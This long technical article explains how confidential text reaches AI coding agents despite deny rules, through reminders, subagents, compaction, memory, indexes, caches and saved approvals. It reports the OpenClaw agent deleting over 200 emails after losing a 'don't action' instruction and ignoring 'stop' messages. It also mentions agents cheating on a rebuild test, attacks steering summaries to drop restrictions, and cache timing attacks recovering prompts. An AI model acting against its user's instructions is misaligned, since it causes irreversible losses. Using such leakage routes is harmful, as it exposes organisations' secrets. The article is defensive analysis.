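1. It takes place when a program opens the file, because a command identifies a program and only the opening identifies the file.
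2. Permission to read does not pass to other programs that the permitted reader starts.
3. The process that starts the reader cannot confer the permission. Otherwise the agent could obtain it simply by starting the compiler.
4. The check limits what the reader may hand back.

None of the systems Roy surveyed has the third property. The fourth goes beyond access control, since it concerns the release of information after an authorised read (a form of declassification). Roy's own rule is lenient on this point because it lets error messages quote the line at fault, so an agent that can provoke errors in many places could collect more than one line.

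### Keeping the file out of reach

The simplest remedy is to keep the file where the agent cannot reach it under any name. The firm could store secrets/pricing.md on another machine, where no command, hook or file tool on the agent's machine would find it. Anthropic applies this principle to passwords and access tokens. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the central argument of Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

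A container can achieve the same on one machine if the whole agent runs inside it and the protected folder stays outside. Anthropic recommends a container or virtual machine around the entire Claude Code process for users who want the file tools, hooks and local servers behind the same boundary as the shell. The user has to check which files are accessible inside the container. If they include the project's version history, deleting the current copy of a protected file is not enough. A container also does not confine services that run elsewhere. OpenAI distinguishes between MCP servers that connect from the user's environment and those that connect from OpenAI's service. A server of the second kind could return the text of a file that it stores.

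This remedy hardly inconveniences the firm, since its agent can draft quotations without the pricing file, but the agent would still find the floor price in the manager's email. The remedy is much harder for Roy to apply, because the solver does not build without the protected files. A research group in that position could compile the protected modules elsewhere and give the agent only the result, with routine names and debugging information removed. Roy notes that groups which distribute proprietary models already accept this kind of exposure, although the constants remain in the compiled file and someone may still reconstruct the method. The arrangement is also tedious if the protected modules change every day.

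Claude Code can let a sandboxed command use a credential without exposing the real value to it. In what Anthropic calls masking, the command receives only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts. Masking suits a secret that a program only passes on, so it would not help with source code that a compiler has to translate or a price that someone has to compare. Most database programs cannot use it either, because they do not send their traffic through the proxy. If a user supplies a pattern for the part of a file to mask and it matches nothing, Claude Code by default issues a warning and leaves the real file readable.

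### A broker under another account

A group that has to build with the protected files can put a trusted broker between the agent and the build. The files belong to a second user account, outside the part of the file system that the agent can see. The agent sends a request that contains only an identifier for a version of its own code. The broker runs a build recipe that the agent cannot edit and returns a filtered reply. An ordinary user can set this up without changing the kernel or the harness.

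A broker comes closer to having Roy's four properties than the other remedies, because the agent no longer starts the compiler or chooses its options. The broker's protection and usefulness then depend on how it filters the compiler's output. If it returns only "passed" or "failed", little of the protected code can leak, but the agent cannot find and correct its mistakes, which was the reason for using it. If the broker returns the full error message, it may reveal protected code by quoting the line at fault. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the recipe. Roy recommends a broker where the protected files are stable and separate from the code under development, and has not adopted one for the solver.

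The pricing firm could use a broker with less trouble. It already has a script that compares a quotation with the floor and answers "yes" or "no", and running that script under another account would make it a broker. The broker could then allow only one question per quotation, so the agent couldn't find the exact floor by asking thirteen times.

### Rules in the kernel

An administrator who controls the machine can make the kernel distinguish between programs. The oldest method is type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain proposed in 1985. As *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype* (Badger, Sterne and colleagues, 1995) describes, each running process belongs to a domain and each file has a type. A table lists what processes in each domain may do with files of each type, and the kernel refuses everything else. A process can enter a new domain by executing a designated program. The Linux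 version, SELinux, attaches the rules to labels rather than program names (Gentoo Wiki, *SELinux/Type enforcement*).

Roy's requirement is easy to write in such a table. The material models get a type that the compiler's domain may read but the agent's domain may not. The table also denies access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. But the agent must be able to start the compiler, which then runs in the privileged domain and produces output the agent can read. The method therefore prevents the agent's scripts from reading the models directly, but the agent can still read them through the compiler's printing mode.

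Type enforcement is also hard to manage. Badger and colleagues found that the tables quickly become too complex to use in practice, so they designed a policy language and a way to assign types to whole folders. Roy could not install such a policy anyway, because containers share their host machine's kernel, and only an administrator of that machine can load a policy.

A newer approach tracks the ancestry of processes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attaches labels to processes, files and network connections inside the Linux kernel. A process passes its labels to the processes it starts, and a process that reads a labelled file acquires the file's label. A rule can require that the process reading a file does, or does not, descend from a particular program. The agent can add its own rules, but it cannot weaken rules loaded before it started.

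Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded sequences of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule drawn from a real project. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations, while three systems that examine prompts or tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent. Most of the difference came from actions hidden in scripts or auxiliary files. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, nearly always because a language model had translated the written rule too broadly. It slowed replayed agent work by 1.9 per cent and a heavy software build by up to 8.4 per cent. These figures cover general project rules, such as running the tests before committing a change, and don't specifically measure how well ActPlane keeps files secret.

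Of the systems Roy surveyed, ActPlane comes closest to meeting the requirement, but it has the same inheritance problem with the solver. The compiler descends from the agent, so a rule against the agent's descendants stops the build, and the agent can also use any exception made for the compiler. Zheng and colleagues say that starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels, which seems to contradict this reading, but they also say that nobody lower in the hierarchy can remove inherited safety labels. If a fresh start did remove the label that identifies the agent's descendants, the agent could escape the rule by starting a new subprocess.

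Data labels could also be used to let the compiler read the file while stopping anything that carries the file's label from leaving the machine. But ActPlane labels whole processes and files without examining their contents. Once the harness read any output from the compiler, even the word "done", it would presumably carry the label too and could no longer contact the model service.

Of the other systems, which meet only part of the requirement, Roy considers PORTICO the closest match. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents it as a monitor that grants an agent access to a file for one stage of a task and withdraws it when a trusted signal, such as a passing test, ends the stage. In a controlled comparison, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after its stage had ended, while an otherwise identical system without withdrawal allowed all ten. PORTICO could keep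 an agent from returning to the pricing file after a task that required it. But it regulates a single reader, so it does not separate the agent from the compiler, and any text the agent has already read stays in its context after the permission is withdrawn.

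## Text that enters the context without a read request

Deny rules and sandboxes respond to requests to open something, but the harness adds much of an agent's context without such a request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's prompt as only a small part of the context. Much of the rest comes from the system prompt, instruction files, memory and skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs).

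In a sample session in Anthropic's guide *Explore the context window* (May 2026), Claude Code loads 7,850 tokens (words or parts of words) before the user types anything, and the user's prompt adds 45. None of the earlier text appears in the terminal. More than half of it is the system prompt, though Anthropic reported in July that it had cut that prompt by over 80 per cent for its newer models. Another 2,800 tokens come from memory notes and instruction files, which may well contain a firm's own information.

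### What Claude Code adds, in order of arrival

A Read deny rule covers some of these additions. The last column of the table shows which ones Anthropic's permissions guide lists as covered.

| What arrives | Who determines the text | Does the model make a tool call? | On the list for Read deny rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Claude Code's developers, plus anything the user appends | no | no |
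| Repository state: branch, changed files, recent commits | whoever made the changes | no | no |
| Memory notes | the model, in earlier sessions | no | no |
| Instruction files and their imports | whoever wrote them | no | no |
| Files and images named in the user's message | the user | no | yes |
| Editor selection and open file | the user, often without thinking about it | no | yes |
| Hook output | whoever wrote the hook | not for this text, though a tool call may trigger the hook | no |
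| A file re-read after it changes | whoever changed it | no, but the model read it earlier | yes |
| A subagent's report | the subagent | yes, to start the subagent | no |
| Files re-read after compaction | Claude Code, from files the model has used | no | no |

An item missing from the list may still get some protection that Anthropic has not described. But rulestack's test on version 2.1.285 showed that imported text entered the context despite a deny rule.

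Repository state consists mostly of names, but it can also reveal what files contain, because recent commits normally come with the messages colleagues wrote to explain them. If someone described a change to the pricing file as "raise floor to 4,150", the agent has the floor price before the salesperson types anything.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the instruction files in the working directory and every directory above it at the start of a session. It loads those in subfolders once the agent works there. An instruction file can import another file with an @ sign followed by a path, and the imported file can import more, up to four steps deep. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's imports lead outside the working directory. The firm's secrets folder is inside that directory, so importing a file from it would not trigger the approval request.

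An @ sign followed by a path imports that file from anywhere in the project's instructions, unless the path is in code formatting. Under the documented syntax, the instruction "never open @secrets/pricing.md" would therefore import the pricing file into every session.

Claude Code automatically loads the start of the memory index into the context, but the model opens the detailed notes with the ordinary file tools. A Read deny rule on the memory folder should block the detailed notes, but it might not keep the index out of the context.

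Claude Code runs the user's hooks at fixed points, such as after each edit. According to Anthropic, when a hook finishes normally, the text it prints goes to a debugging log. To reach the model, text has to be in a designated field of the hook's reply, and Claude Code then adds it in full. Because hooks run outside the sandbox, a hook that recalculates the margin after every edit to a quotation could open the pricing file and return the floor price along with its result. Claude Code used to drop the text from a hook that ran before a tool call if the call then failed, but Anthropic treated this as a bug and fixed it in version 2.1.110, in April 2026.

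Compaction brings files back into the context. According to Anthropic, right after Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, it re-reads up to five of the files that the model has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, only its path returns. Suppose the agent read the pricing file in the morning, the firm added its deny rule at noon, and compaction took place at three. If the file was short and someone had just updated it, Claude Code would probably try to re-read it. The firm would have to test whether the new rule would stop this by using a planted marker, as rulestack did for other routes.

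### How a system reminder reaches the model

Much of this material takes the form of a system reminder, a message that the harness adds to the conversation without a request from the user or the model. Anthropic's glossary counts instruction files, hook text, the list of available skills and notes about changed files among them. A reminder gets to the model like this:

1. Something happens in the session. It starts, for example, or a hook returns text, or a file that the model read earlier changes on disk.
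2. Claude Code composes the message. For a hook, this is the text that the hook returned. For a changed file, the glossary mentions only a note, but the permissions guide refers to a file that Claude Code re-reads, so the message can presumably include some of the new text.
3. Claude Code inserts the message into the conversation. For some models it is a separate message with the same role as the system prompt. For others it sits inside a user message, between tags that mark it as a reminder.
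4. Claude Code sends the conversation to the model with the next request.

The model cannot prevent a reminder from entering the context because it has no part in adding it. A file's text stays out if the model doesn't request the file, but a reminder's text is already in the input when the model computes the first word of its response.

Users may notice a system reminder only by its effects. In an example from Anthropic, an agent adds a line to a commit crediting Claude as co-author, although nobody asked it to. The instruction may have come from a reminder.

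Pydantic AI Harness, a toolkit for building agents, also uses reminders. Its developers explain that models gradually stop following their initial instructions during long tasks, so the harness repeats selected guidance at the very end of the request. It can do this at fixed intervals or when a program detects some condition. A developer who writes such a program can have it insert anything it can read.

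There seems to be no published case of a system reminder exposing an excluded file in everyday work. The closest is rulestack's import test, because instruction files reach the model as reminders and any files they import load with them. For hook text, the risk follows from the design, because the harness receives finished text from a script and has no file path to check against the deny rule. It would therefore pass on the firm's floor price as readily as a formatting error.

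### The pricing file in an open editor tab

Suppose the salesperson works in an editor connected to Claude Code. She has secrets/pricing.md open and has highlighted the line with the floor price. She then asks the agent to draft a quotation for Brandt, a customer.

The editor shares the open file, its path and the highlighted text with Claude Code. Claude Code finds that the path matches Read(./secrets/**) and leaves out the file and the highlighted text. The model never requested the file and never receives the price. For this tab, the deny rule would satisfy the content reading.

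The rule might not work in every office because it depends on the current directory, as it did in Bell Main's session. If the agent is working in a folder called quotes, next to the secrets folder, the tab's path does not match the rule and the highlighted line can go to the model.

The version may also matter, since Anthropic does not say when the coverage of editor context and changed files began. It also calls the coverage of editor context best-effort in one passage but describes it without qualification in another. An office that relies on this protection should test its own version.

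Whether the rule applies also depends on which tab the text is in. If the salesperson has copied the price into her draft for Brandt and highlights it there, the selection has the draft's path, and the agent is allowed to read the draft.

She can even reveal the floor price by correcting the agent. Suppose the agent proposes 3,900 euros, and the editor shows her the proposed file before Claude Code saves it. She changes the figure to 4,150 and accepts. According to Anthropic's release notes, the tool that writes files has informed the model of such edits since version 2.1.110. This is useful because the agent would otherwise keep working from a figure that is no longer in the file. But it also means the model receives the floor price through a file that no rule protects. The model may not be able to tell from one correction that 4,150 is the minimum, but it could infer this after a few.

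Text can also enter the context through commands that she runs herself. Anthropic explains that if she types an exclamation mark before a shell command, Claude Code runs it and adds both the command and its output to her message. She might print the pricing file this way to refresh her memory, without realising that the agent receives it too.

### Reports from subagents

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which has its own context and sends back a report. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens of text. The files themselves stay out of the main agent's context to save space.

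Deny rules on files do not keep the files' content out of the agent's context. The salesperson's agent might ask a subagent to read the correspondence with Brandt and summarise what matters for the quotation. The subagent opens the manager's email, which it is allowed to do, and reports that the firm cannot go below 4,150 euros. The main agent has opened neither the pricing file nor the email, and its only tool call was to start the subagent. Even a rule that blocked the main agent from reading the email would not catch the report, because the rule matches paths and the report is new text without one.

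The salesperson would have trouble tracing the figure. Her terminal shows a brief mention of the report but none of the subagent's file reads, so she would have to look through the subagent's transcript to find the email.

Restricted text can also reach a subagent without a read request. A subagent normally starts without the main conversation or the main agent's memory notes, but most kinds load the project's instruction files and anything those files import. If an instruction file imported the pricing file, nearly every subagent would receive it. Claude Code can also start a subagent as a fork, with a copy of the whole conversation so far, including any restricted text the main agent has already received.

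A subagent can still help protect information if someone limits what it may report. A subagent that could answer only "acceptable" or "too low" would disclose much less than one that writes freely, though repeated questions would narrow down the floor.

### Closing some routes and opening others

Anthropic has extended the deny rules to one kind of attachment after another, including pasted images and folder listings. Users can also turn on a setting that makes the file tools refuse anything outside the working directories, and Claude Code then leaves out attachments from those locations too. The setting would exclude a price list open in another project's folder, even if no deny rule covered it.

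In November 2026, Anthropic made two changes to Claude Code that reduced how much text enters its context without a read request. Claude Code stopped automatically installing its editor extension when someone starts it in an editor's terminal, so fewer people are likely to share their open tabs without choosing to. It also stopped loading skills from subfolders of the starting folder when the sandbox is on, unless the user starts a session in that subfolder or moves the session there.

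Over the same months, new features added more ways for text to enter the context. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents from several companies. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code has automatically loaded this file and expanded any imports in it if the project has no instruction file specifically for Claude Code. A path with an @ sign that previously had no effect in Claude Code may now add another file to the context, even if the person who wrote the path has never used Claude Code.

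Some of the new text comes from sources other than files. Since 6 November, Claude Code has moved long MCP server jobs to the background and told the model the result when each job finishes, which may be well after the model has moved on to something else. Anthropic is also previewing channels, which push messages from services such as Telegram and Discord into a running session. A manager who writes "don't go under 4,150" from a phone would put the floor price directly into the context. Add-ons (mods) can attach text to the user's message. Since 4 November, Anthropic has kept that text in the user's turn instead of sending it as a system message.

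A path rule cannot cover a chat message or the result of a remote job, because neither has a path. Extending the rules feature by feature also leaves each new feature uncovered until someone adds a rule for it. This gap is the main argument for a common check on everything that enters the context.

Users can find out some of what enters the context automatically. One command lists the instruction and memory files that Claude Code has loaded, and a hook can log each instruction file and why it was loaded. Users can also start Claude Code in what Anthropic calls bare mode, which skips hooks, installed plugins, MCP servers, memory and instruction files. This removes most of the automatic additions, but it also removes the firm's instructions on how to write a quotation, so bare mode suits short scripted jobs better than a salesperson's daily work.

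### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Office software has the same problem on a larger scale, since an assistant may search a person's whole mailbox to answer a question. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, but the label alone does not keep the item away from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains that the company also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) policy with a rule that applies to Copilot and acts on the label.

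In early 2026, Copilot's chat feature summarised confidential emails even though they had a sensitivity label and customers had configured a data loss prevention policy. Microsoft acknowledged this in a notice quoted by Windows Central. Customers discovered the fault on 21 January, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, so it may have begun earlier.

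TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox was not affected, but TechRadar notes that sent messages presumably include their threads, including some incoming mail. Copilot could then have received the text of a confidential message in the inbox through the user's reply to it.

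Microsoft deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide to fix the fault. In a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft maintained that access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot had not excluded protected content as it was supposed to.

Both parts of the statement can be true. The emails were in the users' own folders and those users were allowed to open them, so on the access reading nothing had gone wrong. The companies had wanted something closer to the content reading, which keeps labelled text out of the assistant's context even when the person asking can read it. That depended on the code that gathers emails for Copilot, and that code failed for two folders.

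An administrator could not have found the fault by reviewing the policy, because the policy was correct. A test with a labelled email in the inbox would also have passed. To find the fault, the administrator would have had to put labelled messages in each folder and ask Copilot about them.

Bertram warns that even when a policy works, information can still leak through citations, file titles and files that users upload with their prompts. New features also need their own controls. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control that Microsoft expects to release in January 2027 for Cowork, a newer feature. It would keep emails and files out of Cowork's answers if a company has classified them as sensitive but nobody has labelled them.

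## Summaries, memory and caches as copies the rule does not name

A deny rule on the pricing file does not cover copies of its text elsewhere, such as in the manager's email. The harness usually keeps no record linking a copy to its source. A person made the copy in that email, but agents and the programs around them make many more in ordinary operation.

Suppose the agent opened the pricing file on Monday morning and the firm added its deny rule at noon. By Friday, the floor price could be in any of these places:

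| Derived copy | What makes it | How the text gets back into a context |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction summary | the model, when a conversation gets too long | the harness starts the shortened conversation with it |
| Memory note | the model, in the course of its work | the harness loads it, or the model looks it up |
| Search index entry | an indexing program, often on a schedule | a search returns the stored passage |
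| Saved approval rule | the harness, when the user approves a command for good | the agent reads the settings file |
| Transcript | the harness, continuously | someone resumes the session, or the agent searches old sessions |

### What compaction does to a sentence

Most coding agents shorten long conversations in much the same way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90 to 95 per cent of the model's length limit. The process then runs like this:

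1. The harness notices that the conversation has reached the threshold.
2. It sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary of progress so far.
3. The model writes the summary in its own words.
4. The harness drops the old conversation from the context and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Some text survives word for word because the harness reloads it from its source. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at startup, including the main instruction file and the memory notes. It also restores skills the agent has used, though it cuts long ones and may drop the oldest. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages. Except for the few files that Claude Code re-reads, other text survives only if the model restates it.

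Before compaction, the floor price sits in a tool result next to a tool call that contains the path secrets/pricing.md, so a harness could in principle use the path to find the text and remove it. After compaction, there may be only a summary such as "Quotation for Brandt in progress, delivery in March, never quote below 4,150", which includes the price without the path. The model may mention where a statement came from, but only in ordinary prose, which a program cannot rely on.

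The summary also turns a fact about the firm, recorded in the pricing file, into an order. That may help it last, because the next summary starts from this one, and a summarising prompt may include an instruction to keep constraints, as the one Salle and colleagues used did.

Salle and colleagues compared five ways of compacting, two of which would treat the floor price very differently. One replaces older tool results with a placeholder but keeps the tool's name and arguments. This would remove the pricing file's text but leave its path, and the price would remain wherever the model had repeated it in its own messages. The other saves the entire conversation to a file before summarising it and gives the agent the file's location. This creates a complete second copy outside the secrets folder. On a test of reproducing research papers, two models scored about the same with this second method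 as with ordinary summaries, and a third model's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

A user who wants the price out of the context can clear the conversation instead of compacting it, but the memory notes and the transcript remain. The user can also tell Claude Code what a summary should focus on, but a request to leave out prices would work only if the model followed it.

### Restrictions that the summary leaves out

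Compaction can also lose text that the user wanted to keep. Suppose the salesperson knows that the floor price is somewhere in the mailbox and tells the agent not to open messages from the finance department. This restriction is only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent continues the quotation as though she had never said it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often instructions survive compaction. They inserted instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" into long histories from chat, tool use and research, then had several systems compact them. On average, 17 per cent of the instructions survived. On one dataset, the best survival rates were around 90 per cent for histories of 10,000 tokens, and fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000. Marking an instruction as important helped, but not nearly enough. In one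 typical set-up, it raised survival from 9 to 22 per cent.

Instructions seem to survive compaction more often in real sessions. Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the 269 user instructions in 44 recorded Claude Code sessions survived the next compaction. Much of the gap probably comes from Wang and colleagues' test conditions. They mostly used open-weight models, built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, and usually put the instruction at the beginning, where summaries were most likely to miss it.

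The 81 per cent average overstates how well a rule like "don't read X" survives summarisation, though. In the same sessions, summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It can also recover much of the goal from the files it has already written, whereas a prohibition typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

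The losses accumulate over a long task because each summary builds on the last. In a test where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Both are well behind today's models, and Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries. They found that the cheating in their runs began before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot have started it.

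*Governance Decay*, another 2026 paper, describes a deliberate version in which an attacker steers the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate restriction.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping restrictions separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness attaches after every compaction. This preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) interprets such results as evidence that instructions are lost through rewriting a conversation rather than shortening it. It also cites a coding test in which agents solved as many tasks with placeholders as with summaries. That test cannot show whether rewriting is the cause because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

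The separate list has an awkward side effect for the pricing firm. If the salesperson types "never go below 4,150", the small model should classify this as a lasting instruction and keep the floor price for the rest of the session. A deny rule can't be forgotten, because it is stored in the settings, which compaction doesn't change. Anthropic advises putting restrictions that don't fit into a deny rule in the project's main instruction file. Instructions that Claude Code loads only for particular files are summarised away with everything else.

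### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was sorting her email. It ran on a computer in her home. According to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails.

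The deletions themselves are well supported, because Yue published a screenshot of the agent's commands and her attempts to interrupt it. The cause is less certain. Yue wrote that the large inbox had triggered compaction and that "it lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her, and CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published session logs or a technical investigation by the developers. (CoClaw dates the posts to 20 February. Willison and the database have the 23rd.)

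Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that she had earlier deleted such instructions but might have missed one. The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent kept going after she sent new messages saying "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything".

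Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a different inbox, an open-weight model and the summarising prompt they associate with the incident. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. That makes Yue's explanation plausible, but in the other two the agent deleted email even though the summary still contained the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions.

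According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent apologised and said it would record the director's request as a permanent rule. That would at least have moved the request out of the conversation, but the rule would still have been an instruction rather than an enforced setting.

### Notes that outlast their source

A compaction summary belongs to one conversation. Long-term memory carries text into later ones, which may concern another customer and take place months afterwards.

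The model often decides what to write down. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated 60 sessions of office work with each of six models. Whenever a document arrived, the harness prompted the model for what was worth remembering, and the model returned a topic, a value and any standing instruction. The harness stored this output and added it to the context when a later request concerned the same topic. Every five sessions, it merged the notes on each topic and kept the newest value.

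In the simplest version of this memory, a note did not record its source. An agent that had seen the pricing file might store "minimum for a standard job: 4,150", and nobody could tell later whether the figure came from the file, the manager's email or the salesperson. It is also hard to predict whether a given model would save the note. From legitimate outside documents, GPT-6 Luna saved 14 of 15 contact addresses but none of 8 bank accounts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved all the addresses and accounts.

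Motwani was studying attacks, so some of the documents contained false details that could later misdirect a payment. The harness withdrew those documents at the end of each run, but 67 to 93 per cent of the false notes that a model had saved remained in memory, because they had no source the harness could use to find them. Setting an expiry date on verbatim copies of tool output had made no difference, because the false details lasted in the model's own notes.

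The firm would face the same difficulty if it deleted the pricing file or denied access to it. Motwani's requests were short and invented, and the percentages would differ in a real office, but a note without a source is equally hard to trace anywhere. When the harness recorded sources, withdrawing a document removed every false note that came from it.

Claude Code keeps its notes in files that the user can open and edit, so someone at the firm could search them for 4,150. The search would miss a note that the minimum is "a little over four thousand".

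Memory systems also lose the conditions attached to a statement. If the manager's email gives the floor price "for internal planning only", the system may keep the price and drop the condition when it condenses its notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this authority collapse and reports it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Old notes can also do harm. Once the facts had changed, agents whose memory systems only added notes performed worse than agents with no memory. If a firm raised its floor price to 4,400 euros, its agent could still be defending the old one of 4,150.

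### Search indexes and withdrawn access

Many office assistants find documents through an index. An indexing program reads the documents in advance, cuts them into passages and stores each passage in a form searchable by meaning. When someone asks a question, the system picks the closest passages and puts them in the model's context without opening the original documents.

An index that serves several people should return to each person only the passages that person may read. A common way to do this is to copy the list of permitted readers along with the text and filter the search results by that list. Suppose the indexing program runs at nine, when the sales team may still read the pricing file. At noon the firm withdraws the team's access. At three, a salesperson's agent searches for the minimum price of a standard job. The copied list still includes the sales team, so the search returns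 the passage from the pricing file.

The passage stays available until the index updates its list. That may take a long time if the indexing program processes only files whose text has changed, because changing who can read a file does not change its text. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in remembering the result of an earlier check. Checking permissions with the original system at every search would avoid it, but searches would be slower and would fail when that system is down.

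Lasso Security, an Israeli security company, documented a large public example in *Wayback Copilot* (2025). Lasso found that Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot assistant, which draws on the Bing search engine, could reproduce material from one of Lasso's own private GitHub repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Bing had stored a copy. Lasso then looked for other repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 and had since become private or disappeared. It recovered data from more than 20,000 of them, belonging to over 16,000 organisations. The data included several hundred access tokens and keys.

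GitHub's own access control worked throughout, and a visitor to one of the private repositories saw an error page. Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it low severity. In December 2024, Microsoft removed the links to stored pages from Bing's results and closed the address where people could view them. Lasso found that people could no longer open the copies but Copilot could still retrieve the data. The case is almost two years old and does not show how Copilot behaves today.

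### Caches that supply text and caches that save work

Bing's stored pages were a content cache, which keeps text and returns it in place of the original. Such a cache can therefore give an agent material that it could no longer get from the source. The harness should treat the cache like any other copy.

A prompt cache stores the intermediate values that a model calculates for each token in a prompt. Each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with exactly the same text have the same values for the shared beginning. The provider can reuse those values and calculate only the remainder. Codex avoids recalculating the values for its history by resending it unchanged.

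Reusing these values adds no text to the prompt, so a prompt cache cannot introduce the floor price if it is not already there. The harness still has to send the whole prompt or refer to it, and the cache only speeds up the parts that match. With a cache, though, removing the price takes more computation than leaving it in. Deleting a line from early in the conversation changes the text before everything that follows, so the provider has to recalculate all of it.

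A prompt cache can still reveal information about recent prompts to anyone who shares it, because the model starts answering sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. An outsider can guess how a prompt begins, send that text and time the response. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared cached prompts between customers. They sent a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from a second account, and compared the second prompt's response time with those of fresh prompts. They repeated this often enough to tell a real difference from ordinary variation in network speed. Seven of the 17 providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts between unrelated customers. Gu and colleagues informed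 the providers before publishing, and several stopped sharing caches across organisations or explained their practice more clearly.

The audit detected sharing but did not reconstruct anyone's prompt. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered other users' prompts from a shared system by guessing one token at a time and observing which guess matched the cache. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but means repeating calculations that could safely be shared. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest sharing only the parts the system classifies as harmless and keeping the rest private.

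The pricing firm faces little risk if its provider keeps customers separate. A colleague on the same account could still test guesses at the floor price, but would need to know the exact text that comes before it in the prompt.

### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code asks the user before it runs certain shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves an allow rule in a settings file inside the project. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full command. When the full command is saved, any password in it is saved too. A deny rule on the .env file that the password came from does not cover the copy in the settings file.

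On 5 November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 copies of these files on public GitHub pages, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122 contained at least one secret. They held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. In half of the affected repositories, the secrets had been public for at least 217 days. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mentions a further 1,160 in older versions of projects, in shared settings and in transcripts that people had stored with their code, which brings the total to 2,539.

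Apiiro did not test the passwords, so many may be out of date, although one company confirmed that its key still worked. The security company Lakera had already seen the same files in published software packages. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published in bdtechtalks, reports 428 files, 33 of them with working credentials, among roughly 46,500 packages.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool had never removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was looking into prevention. He said that the file is supposed to stay on the user's computer and that Claude Code tells Git to ignore it, so people must have created and uploaded these copies by hand. Apiiro's data make that doubtful as a general explanation, because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed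 the file. The instruction to ignore the file also applies only on one user's computer and has no effect if Git is already tracking the file.

Cherny recommended auto mode, which relies less on saved rules, and scanning projects for secrets, but neither fully solves the problem. A reader pointed out that auto mode can also save a sensitive command, which Cherny called a "good catch", and TechSpot reports that two popular scanners both missed 215 of the secrets. Users first reported the problem in August 2025, but an automated program closed the report after 60 days without activity.

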